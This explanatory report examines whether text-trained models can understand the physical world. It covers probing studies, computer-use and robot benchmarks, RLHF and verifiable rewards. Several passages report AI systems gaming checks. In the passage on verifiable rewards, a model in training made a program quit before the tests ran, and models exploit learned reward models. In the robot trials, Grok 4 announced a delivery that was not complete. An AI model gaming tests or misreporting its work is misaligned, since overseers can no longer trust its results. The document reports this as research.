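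### Can thinking be separated from the body?

Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be cleanly separated. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls the belief that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy, and cites research suggesting that people's abstract thinking relies on the brain's systems for perceiving and moving. If she is right, definitions of AGI that exclude physical work have no clear boundary. For example, an insurance investigator may spend all day at a desk reading witness statements, but still has to know how a car behaves when it skids.

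Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses. He sees no good reason why it could not think about numbers, logic or its own existence. If it could also use language, it could learn about history and science. But it would not fully grasp what red looks like or know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses does not rule out thought in language models, but he does not claim that they can think.

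The two views are compatible. Mitchell's evidence concerns how people think, and a machine might reach the same answers in another way. AI systems without bodies have solved open problems in mathematics, so at least that kind of thinking does not require a body. Her argument is more convincing for desk jobs like the investigator's, where the text describes physical events and the writers assumed their readers had bodies.

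### What researchers find inside text-trained models

Whether text can teach a model about the world is partly an empirical question, because researchers can examine what a model represents internally. Their usual tool is a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A linear probe has the form:

ŷ = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activations and ŷ is the estimated fact. The researchers fit W and b on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new examples. Because a linear probe is simple, success suggests that the fact is already easy to read from the activations.

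Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no rules or description of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate stayed almost as low when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and then tested the model on those games.

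A probe could read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations to flip a disc on this internal board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. This is the most important result because it shows that the model used the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear one works if it looks for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white.

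The experiment shows that predicting the next token can produce a model of the situation behind the text. However, a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while a news report leaves out nearly everything about the street where the event happened.

Later work also found that a model can predict well with an inaccurate picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid directions fell to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes formed better maps, perhaps because these routes covered more of the possible turns.

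In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravitation, and that law changed from one sample of solar systems to another. LeCun says that choosing the right representation made planetary motion simple for astronomers, and this model predicted the motion without finding that representation.

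In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of places and historical figures to Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text. They used linear probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude and the year each person died. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in position, but it did much worse within New York City.

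Building a crude map may not take much intelligence. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009) that the approximate positions of American cities can be estimated from how their names occur together in text. Writers mention nearby cities together more often, so a model that tracks these patterns will pick up some geography. This supports the view that text contains a good deal of information about the physical world, but it weakens the claim that the models have a sophisticated understanding of space. Recovering a map from a model with a probe also does not show that the model uses the map to plan a route.

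**Similar representations in language and vision.** Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared language models with vision models, using about a thousand images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, they found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly and the ten images that the vision model represented most similarly, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. The alignment score for n items is:

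score = (1/n) × Σ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / 10

Tᵢ and Vᵢ are the two lists for item i. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, and the researchers took this as a sign that different models are converging on a shared picture of reality. But the best score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, which is well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far from agreement. Some overlap was also likely because the captions described the images.

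Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score higher on common similarity measures partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole representations converge mostly disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and argued that it could not answer questions about a picture. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried something close to this in *It's a (Blind) Match!*. They matched categories of images to words using only the similarities within each set, without any captioned examples, and often succeeded for small groups of categories. If cats resemble dogs more than lorries in both text and photographs, that gives some clue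 about which word belongs to which picture. The method is far from answering questions about a scene, but it shows that form alone carries more information about the world than Bender and Koller allowed.

### Is predicting words the wrong task?

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that prediction could probably produce a good world model, but that predicting words most probably could not, because language carries too little information. His objection to the training task is therefore largely an objection to text.

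LeCun has a separate objection to predicting video the way language models predict text. If a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left (−1) or one metre right (+1), a model that minimises average squared error will predict 0, where the ball never ends up. A language model avoids this by giving "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, which is practical because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list every possible video frame, so LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. This is a difficulty for learning from video, but it gives no reason to think that predicting text is a mistake.

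LeCun also said in 2024 that language models produce one token after another without planning their answers. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later reported a counterexample in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", which it then used as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is much easier than planning a building project, but it is still planning, and the model learned to do it mainly by predicting tokens.

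### Models that see and act

The leading models now train on images as well as text, and with reinforcement learning, which changes all three criticisms. The objection to next-token prediction applies only to the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

The claim that these models never act is also out of date. A coding agent sees the effects of its own changes, so Pearl's limit on passive observation does not apply to it. In April 2026, however, LeCun said that almost no current agentic systems (those that take actions) can predict the results of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has since written a program to check its own predictions in the ARC-AGI-3 games. LeCun also told Fridman that the reality a system learns from could be simulated, so experience inside a computer should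 count.

The criticism that still applies, in a narrower form, is that models lack information. Photographs show a model what a coconut looks like, but not how heavy it is or how hard someone has to hit it to crack it open. Few models have had much chance to learn such things by trying. For today's leading models, LeCun's argument is therefore mainly that they have too little physical experience.

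This shortage matters less if other knowledge can make up for it. Images seem to add little to tasks set in words. Chalmers notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on exams as the version that also took images. He also describes work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. In other experiments he mentions, developers adapted a text-trained model's representations for physical action with only brief extra training. If that holds for harder tasks, a robot could get much of its general knowledge from text and would need physical practice mainly for skills such as grip and balance.

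## How do current models perform at seeing, spatial reasoning and physical work?

If text leaves out too much of the physical world, models that learned mostly from text should do worse on tasks further removed from text. Researchers have tested them on simple pictures, videos, computer screens, household errands and chores that require a pair of arms. The systems that now operate computers and robots are more capable than LeCun suggested in April 2026, when he told an audience that current systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world, as Brown University reported. His description was roughly true of some models in 2024.

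### Pictures, rooms and falling objects

Some of the best-known failures involve simple pictures. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested whether four leading models could tell if two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed and which letter of a word was circled. The models averaged about 58% on questions that people should nearly always get right.

In *Thinking in Space* (2024), Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness using videos filmed while walking through rooms. On questions about distances, sizes and routes, people scored about 79% and the best model about 45%. Reasoning step by step in words did not help the models, but first making a rough map of the room helped them judge distances, so part of the problem was how they used what they saw.

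Other researchers borrow a method from psychologists, who show babies an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and time how long the babies stare. Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of video clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far each model's predictions were from what happened next. A model that has learned that objects persist should make a larger error on the impossible clip. On one set of clips, V-JEPA, a video model from LeCun's group at Meta, identified the impossible one 98% of the time, while language models that accept video scored close to chance. On the harder clips of *IntPhys 2* (2025), however, most models of every kind scored close to chance, and people were nearly perfect.

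All these results predate the models of 2026, so they do not show whether the newest models would still fail the same questions. The best recent evidence on what models can see comes from tests in which they use a computer.

### Operating a computer by sight

OSWorld-Verified is a set of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes each. Future Humanism (2026) reports that people succeed at 72.4% of them and that GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). It worked from the screen alone, with no text description of the buttons and menus, and could not write code instead of clicking. A model with 2024-level vision would have trouble doing that, so the old visual failures have probably become much less common.

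XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong then set longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim by following a guide to an old reimbursement site, finding receipts in an inbox and charges on a bank's website, and copying employee details from an earlier claim. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent should ask the user about any inconsistent evidence. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible, but this doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed.

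Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to add them up. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the scores as:

Partial score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of zero. The full completion rate usually matters more to someone who wants an expenses claim paid.

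| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, 82 offline tasks |

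The middle three rows come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of late November 2026. The Fable score comes from the tracker Steel.dev, which warns that releases and grading differ. OpenAI says Astra took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table omits GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

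The record of 44.3% is uncertain because Snorkel AI also lists Opus 5 at 31.4% with the same settings and doesn't explain the difference. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, so the higher score may be based on fewer tasks. Even 31.4% is well above the best score in June.

On the higher figures, Opus 5 earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish. Simular, which contributed to the benchmark, reports a similar gap for an agent that combines a learned model with symbolic methods. Steel.dev lists the agent at 73.0% for partial credit and 28.3% for full completion, so the symbolic methods have not solved the problem of finishing tasks.

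Weak visual perception does not seem to be the main reason agents fail. XLANG Lab marked the tasks that need precise visual and spatial work, such as rebuilding a part in a design program. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% on those tasks, slightly above its average for all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below its average, with 43.9% against about 49%. The agents more often forgot a condition they had been given, missed a message that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes.

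These are failures of memory and judgement over a long task. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. This gives critics of text little support, because a purely written task of the same length might cause the same trouble. Supporters can't treat the scores as a pure test of vision either, because GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, which let it avoid much of the screen.

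### A language model in charge of a household robot

Many robot makers use a language model to decide what the robot does next and another model to turn that decision into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) tested only the decision-making, using a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The robot's software avoided obstacles, while the language model chose actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph or sending a message.

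The overall job was to deliver butter. The model had to find packages near the door, work out which one held the butter, notice that the customer had moved, wait for the customer to take the butter, plan a route in short stages, and attempt a complete delivery. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same tools, and they had not seen the layout or been told the tasks beforehand.

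People averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. When the customer left the marked spot, every person noticed and asked where they were, but no model did. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the wrong way while trying to get a better view of a bag, concluded it was lost and stopped trying.

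Each model attempted each task only five times, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robots, succeeded in eight of 30 attempts (27%), compared with twelve for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attempts are too few to show that the extra training made it worse. The gap between models and people is too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

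The models are from 2025, and those of late 2026 may do better. But some of the mistakes have persisted in newer models. In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still tended to submit an expenses claim without asking about a missing receipt, which is much like leaving before the customer confirms the pickup.

The models made other mistakes because they lacked information about the robot's body. During testing, they tried to drive down stairs until Sharrock and colleagues told them in one sentence that the robot had wheels. A more complicated robot would need more such sentences than anyone could write.

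### How a robot learns chores

The model that produces the movements is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make one in three steps:

1. They take a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and can answer questions about a photograph.
2. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the motor commands. Each recording comes with an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
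3. Training adjusts the network to output the recorded commands when it receives the images and the instruction.

In the simplest version, the loss has the same form as a language model's:

L(θ) = −Σ log P( aₜ | images, instruction; θ )

Here aₜ is the motor command at time t. For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind researchers divided each kind of arm movement into 256 levels and represented each level as a token, so the network could output motor commands the same way it outputs words. Later models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce about a second of smooth motion at a time.

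Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025), a VLA, controlled a two-armed robot on a wheeled base in homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The model's training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations by similar robots in roughly 100 homes, along with recordings from other kinds of robot and material from the web. With data from that many homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained on data from that home.

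Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations that people recorded over a year. It could then work in unfamiliar places and learn some short new tasks from 100 demonstrations or fewer. Long, delicate tasks such as folding an origami fox needed thousands more.

### Does starting from a language model help?

The RT-2 paper compares two networks of the same size, one trained only on robot data and one that had first learned from web images and text. On objects, backgrounds and surroundings that the robot had not seen, the network trained only on robot data succeeded about 9% of the time, and the other about 42%. Both used the same robot recordings, so the earlier training on web data made the difference.

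Training on web data helped because the robot data covered only a small part of what people ask for. Nobody had to demonstrate moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity, for example, because the network had learned from the web what the celebrity looked like. Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5. Leaving out the web data made little difference to ordinary chores but made the robot much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

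This result counts against the strong claim that what a system learns from text fails outside text. Some of the benefit came from images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of text. But the robots had to understand written instructions, and they applied their knowledge of words to objects on a real table.

The RT-2 paper also supports a narrower version of the criticism, because it reports that web training gave the robot no new motions. The robot could apply the movements in its robot data to new objects, but it could not learn from the web how to wring out a cloth. Text and pictures seem to help a robot decide what to do much more than they help it control its hands.

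### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to start from a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He would have it predict abstract summaries rather than full video frames.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the fullest test of this idea on robots for which results are well documented. Its developers hid parts of videos and trained the system to fill them in. An encoder E turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the list for the hidden part from the list for the visible part:

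loss = | P( E(visible part) ) − E′(hidden part) |

E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It serves as the target, and the loss does not adjust it directly. In practice, this setup prevents the encoder from reducing the loss to zero by giving every video the same list of numbers, which would be useless.

V-JEPA 2 first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict the effects of the arm's movements. The recordings did not need task descriptions or labels for success or failure.

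To make the arm do something, a person supplies a photograph of the result they want. The system imagines many sequences of actions, a₁ to a_T, and looks for the one that minimises:

| P( E(current view), a₁, …, a_T ) − E(goal photograph) |

It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, so it can correct a bad prediction before the error grows.

V-JEPA 2's developers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. Octo, an earlier model that copies demonstrations, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a system that predicted video images took about four minutes.

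This is good evidence that abstract prediction can control a robot with very little robot data, but weak evidence that robots need abstract prediction. Octo was far from the best VLA, and moving a cup across a table is much easier than cleaning a kitchen in an unfamiliar house, which π0.5 could already do. V-JEPA 2 also needed photographs of the intermediate steps for longer tasks, and its results depended on where the camera was placed.

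LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach. When the company launched its website in January, it declared that real intelligence starts in the world and not in language, Quartz reported. By April it had raised over $1 billion. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence of whether the method works better than a VLA. LeCun said that within five years people might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University.

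### Worlds made of pixels

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) is a different kind of world model. It creates a scene from a written description and generates 24 images a second as a user walks around in it. Each new image depends on what the user does, so Genie 3 fits LeCun's definition of a world model. But it predicts the images themselves, which he regards as wasteful.

Quartz describes a common fault in generated video, where a cup someone puts down may change colour or disappear before they reach for it again. Google DeepMind says that Genie 3 can remember details of a place for about a minute after the user looks away. Its scenes last only a few minutes, but predicting pixels has led to progress in making objects persist.

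Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, also makes scenes that people can explore, as three-dimensional spaces. Robots could practise safely in these scenes if the physics were right, including what happens when a robot pulls out the bottom book in a pile. A scene can look consistent from every angle and still be no use for predicting that, so a convincing picture is poor evidence that the physics is right. The model that predicted orbits accurately also implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which shows that accurate output can come from a badly wrong mechanism.

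### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applies the criticism of text to video as well. A person who picks up an egg feels it start to slip and tightens their grip, but a film of the hand captures none of this. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure are therefore collecting the wrong data when they film people doing chores. Collecting data by remote control adds little, because the person steering the robot feels almost no force or touch.

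He also argues that more data may not solve the problem, because nobody understands how to record touch the way engineers understand how to record speech. Engineers spent decades working out which parts of a sound a telephone must carry for a listener to understand it. Only then, he says, did machine learning transform speech recognition, and it learned from signals already processed to bring out those parts.

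The history is weaker evidence for his argument than he suggests. Newer speech systems, such as wav2vec 2.0 (2020), learn directly from the raw sound wave, so the processing was useful but not essential. His main point survives this objection because a video of a hand may not contain the forces at all, whereas raw sound does contain the words.

People can do delicate work by sight with almost no sense of touch. For many years, surgeons using the da Vinci surgical robot felt almost no force through its controls, yet they stitched wounds by watching the thread and the tissue. But they had also spent years handling thread and tissue with their own fingers, experience that a robot lacks if it has only watched videos.

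Brooks quotes several limits listed by his colleague Benjie Holson, including that a robot trained on demonstrations can only do as well as the person controlling it. Physical Intelligence has since overcome this limit with π*0.6 (2025), which started from demonstrations, then improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts and through corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the later training more than doubled the amount of work it did in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

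Holson had also proposed 15 household challenges for humanoid robots. Brooks used two of them to show how far robots had to go: hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Within months, Physical Intelligence trained a model on some of Holson's challenges. Its robots turned a sock inside out, used a key and washed a greasy pan, with simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch in the fingertips. This is the strongest result against Brooks's argument, because he had chosen the list as a measure of dexterity.

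The robots succeeded only about half the time on average, needed separate training for each task, and failed the shirt task. The result shows that many household jobs need less touch than Brooks thought, but the robots are still far from having a hand that can find a coin in a pocket.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that robots in actual use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. He builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but he has also built and sold thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly before 2036 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). He is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing, but much less sure that learning itself is the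 wrong approach. If he is right about the data, the remedy could be better sensors in robots' hands, and machines could learn from the data those sensors collect. His argument would then apply to LeCun's video models as much as to language models, because both have learned almost everything without data from touch.

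## Can people be removed from training?

The household robots learned partly from people who steered them by remote control, and language models depend on people in similar ways. Developers choose a model's design, train it on text that people wrote, and pay contractors to write good answers and judge the model's own. Developers have found substitutes for much of the paid work, but somebody still has to specify what each substitute should reward.

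### Learning from human preferences

Recognising good work is often easier than defining it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip but did not know how to write a formula that would reward one, so they showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict these choices, and trained the robot to move in ways the network predicted the person would prefer. The robot learned to backflip with about an hour of the person's time.

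The second network, called a reward model, gives each clip or answer a number r. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between their numbers:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)) )

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. If it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning in much the same way. Training minimises −log P(chosen over rejected), which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, so no predicted chance can exceed 95%.

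The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this formula a useful approximation of human preferences. But adding 100 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a high reward does not mean an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how the resulting system behaves.

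Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs.
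3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the rewards of its answers. Nobody labelled these prompts.

In its basic form, the third step maximises:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

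The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But there were only about 40 contractors, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training fitted the model to this particular group's preferences.

### How many people do this work?

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* claims, without giving a source, that over 25,000 people work full time reviewing language models' failures and suggesting better answers. Figures from Mercor, a recruitment company that supplies AI developers with professionals such as doctors and lawyers, allow a partial check. In October 2025 Mercor reported over 30,000 contractors, who together earned more than $1.5 million a day at an average of about $85 an hour. That comes to roughly 17,600 hours a day, or 2,200 people working eight-hour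 days. Chollet's figure is about eleven times as large. This is plausible for the whole industry, but Mercor's figures do not confirm it.

Chollet says people patch failed prompts one at a time, in a "constant game of whack-a-mole". For example, ChatGPT used to answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because a trick question in which the weights are equal is common on the web. He says a patched prompt will fail again if it is changed slightly.

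InstructGPT is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. More than 96% of the prompts used to fine-tune it were in English and few were questions about code, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. Correcting some answers can therefore improve others that nobody corrected. However, the model still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise.

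### Games, tests and proofs

In self-play, the method behind the chess program that taught itself, a program plays against a copy of itself. People supply the rules and the goal, and after that they have almost no part in training. Training makes the winner's moves more likely, and the games remain good practice because the copy improves too.

Even a strong self-taught program can have blind spots. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and normally beats professionals. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo had probably practised little against this strategy because a strong player would rarely try it. Outside games, a bigger problem is that few activities have complete rules. Two copies of a model could practise negotiating a lease, but somebody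 would have to define a good outcome.

For code and mathematics, developers can use verifiable rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and a program finds that two are correct. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely because their reward is above average, and the other six less likely because theirs is below it.

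The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) this way without showing it human examples of step-by-step reasoning at that stage. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But it started from a model that had already learned from human text, and the training depended on problems that came with known answers or tests.

A test may also reward the wrong thing. If a program is supposed to sort any list but the tests use only three lists, a model can pass by writing a program that stores those three answers. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make a program quit before all the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass. Developers can fix a loophole once they notice it, but a more capable model may be better at finding others.

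Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, define an "anchor" as the point where outside information or human authority enters a system. They argue that when a program can check every output, the anchor can move from the run to the design stage. People then spend their time on the specification, and the main risk is that it does not match what they wanted.

Proof checkers are much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, but they do not check whether the theorem is the one people meant. In the proof checker Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are treated as natural numbers, so a careless translation into Lean can turn a hard problem into an easy one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that even in the most rigorous scheme it surveyed, a language model writes the statements and selects which cases they cover. A proof can therefore be valid but leave the original problem unsolved, for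 example if it covers only positive numbers and the problem includes negative ones.

People translated problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, a formal proof language, before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted them. Translation errors matter less in training, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still a good example of a proof.

### Models that grade other models

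If no program can check an answer, developers can use another model to grade it. In Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), a model replaced people in comparing answers for harmfulness, but people still wrote the list of principles it used.

Detailed grading can take a lot of human work. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and a language model checks each answer against them. Developers can reuse the criteria for every new model, so grading takes much less of physicians' time than if they had to read every answer.

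A model also learns from its grader's mistakes. If the grader favours long answers, training will produce longer answers whether or not they are better. Christiano and colleagues found that a system could exploit weaknesses in a learned reward, and that collecting new human comparisons during training helped prevent this. A developer who uses a model as the grader may therefore still need people to check the grader.

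### Can models correct themselves?

If a model could find its own mistakes, it would need less help from people or other programs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models often could not judge whether an answer was right, and the request to review it may have encouraged them to change it.

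Earlier researchers had reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising its own. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 95.5% to 97.5%, but people who need the model to solve a problem don't already have the correct answer.

Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a similar test. One task used logical formulas of the kind that SAT solvers handle, whose solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. The results include:

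| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logical formulas | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert-level questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all the questions. On the reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected many wrong answers but changed slightly more from right to wrong. On the formulas, it changed none from right to wrong.

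Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues found that copies of a model debating one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting, so their results do not show that reviewing an answer is the best use of a second attempt.

Models trained to reason now do much of their checking before they answer. Verifiable rewards encourage this, because an attempt that catches its own mistake still earns the full reward if its final answer is correct. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models that did not reason first were more likely to make errors after making earlier ones, while Qwen3's accuracy with reasoning stayed relatively stable over 100 turns. These models learned from outside feedback during training how to check their work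 without it during a task.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including reasoning models, accuracy falls as self-correction continues past a certain point.

### Pairing a model with a verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that separate programs should check what a language model produces. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote on its own worked. In the system the paper proposes, the model suggests a plan and the programs check it for errors, such as loading a parcel onto a lorry that has not arrived. The model then receives the errors and tries again. The system releases a plan only after it passes every check for correctness.

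People stay out of this loop because someone who kept prompting the model could accidentally lead it to the answer, as questioners did with the horse Clever Hans. Instead, an expert helps describe the possible actions and their effects once per field, and the user clarifies the requirements once per problem.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the model solved 82% of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks and 70% of problems about moving goods. It solved only about 10% in Mystery BlocksWorld, the disguised version of the block puzzle. There, the verifier could reject bad plans, but the model rarely produced a good one.

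Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tried the same arrangement with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model:

| Problem | Model alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, plans of at least 20 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% |

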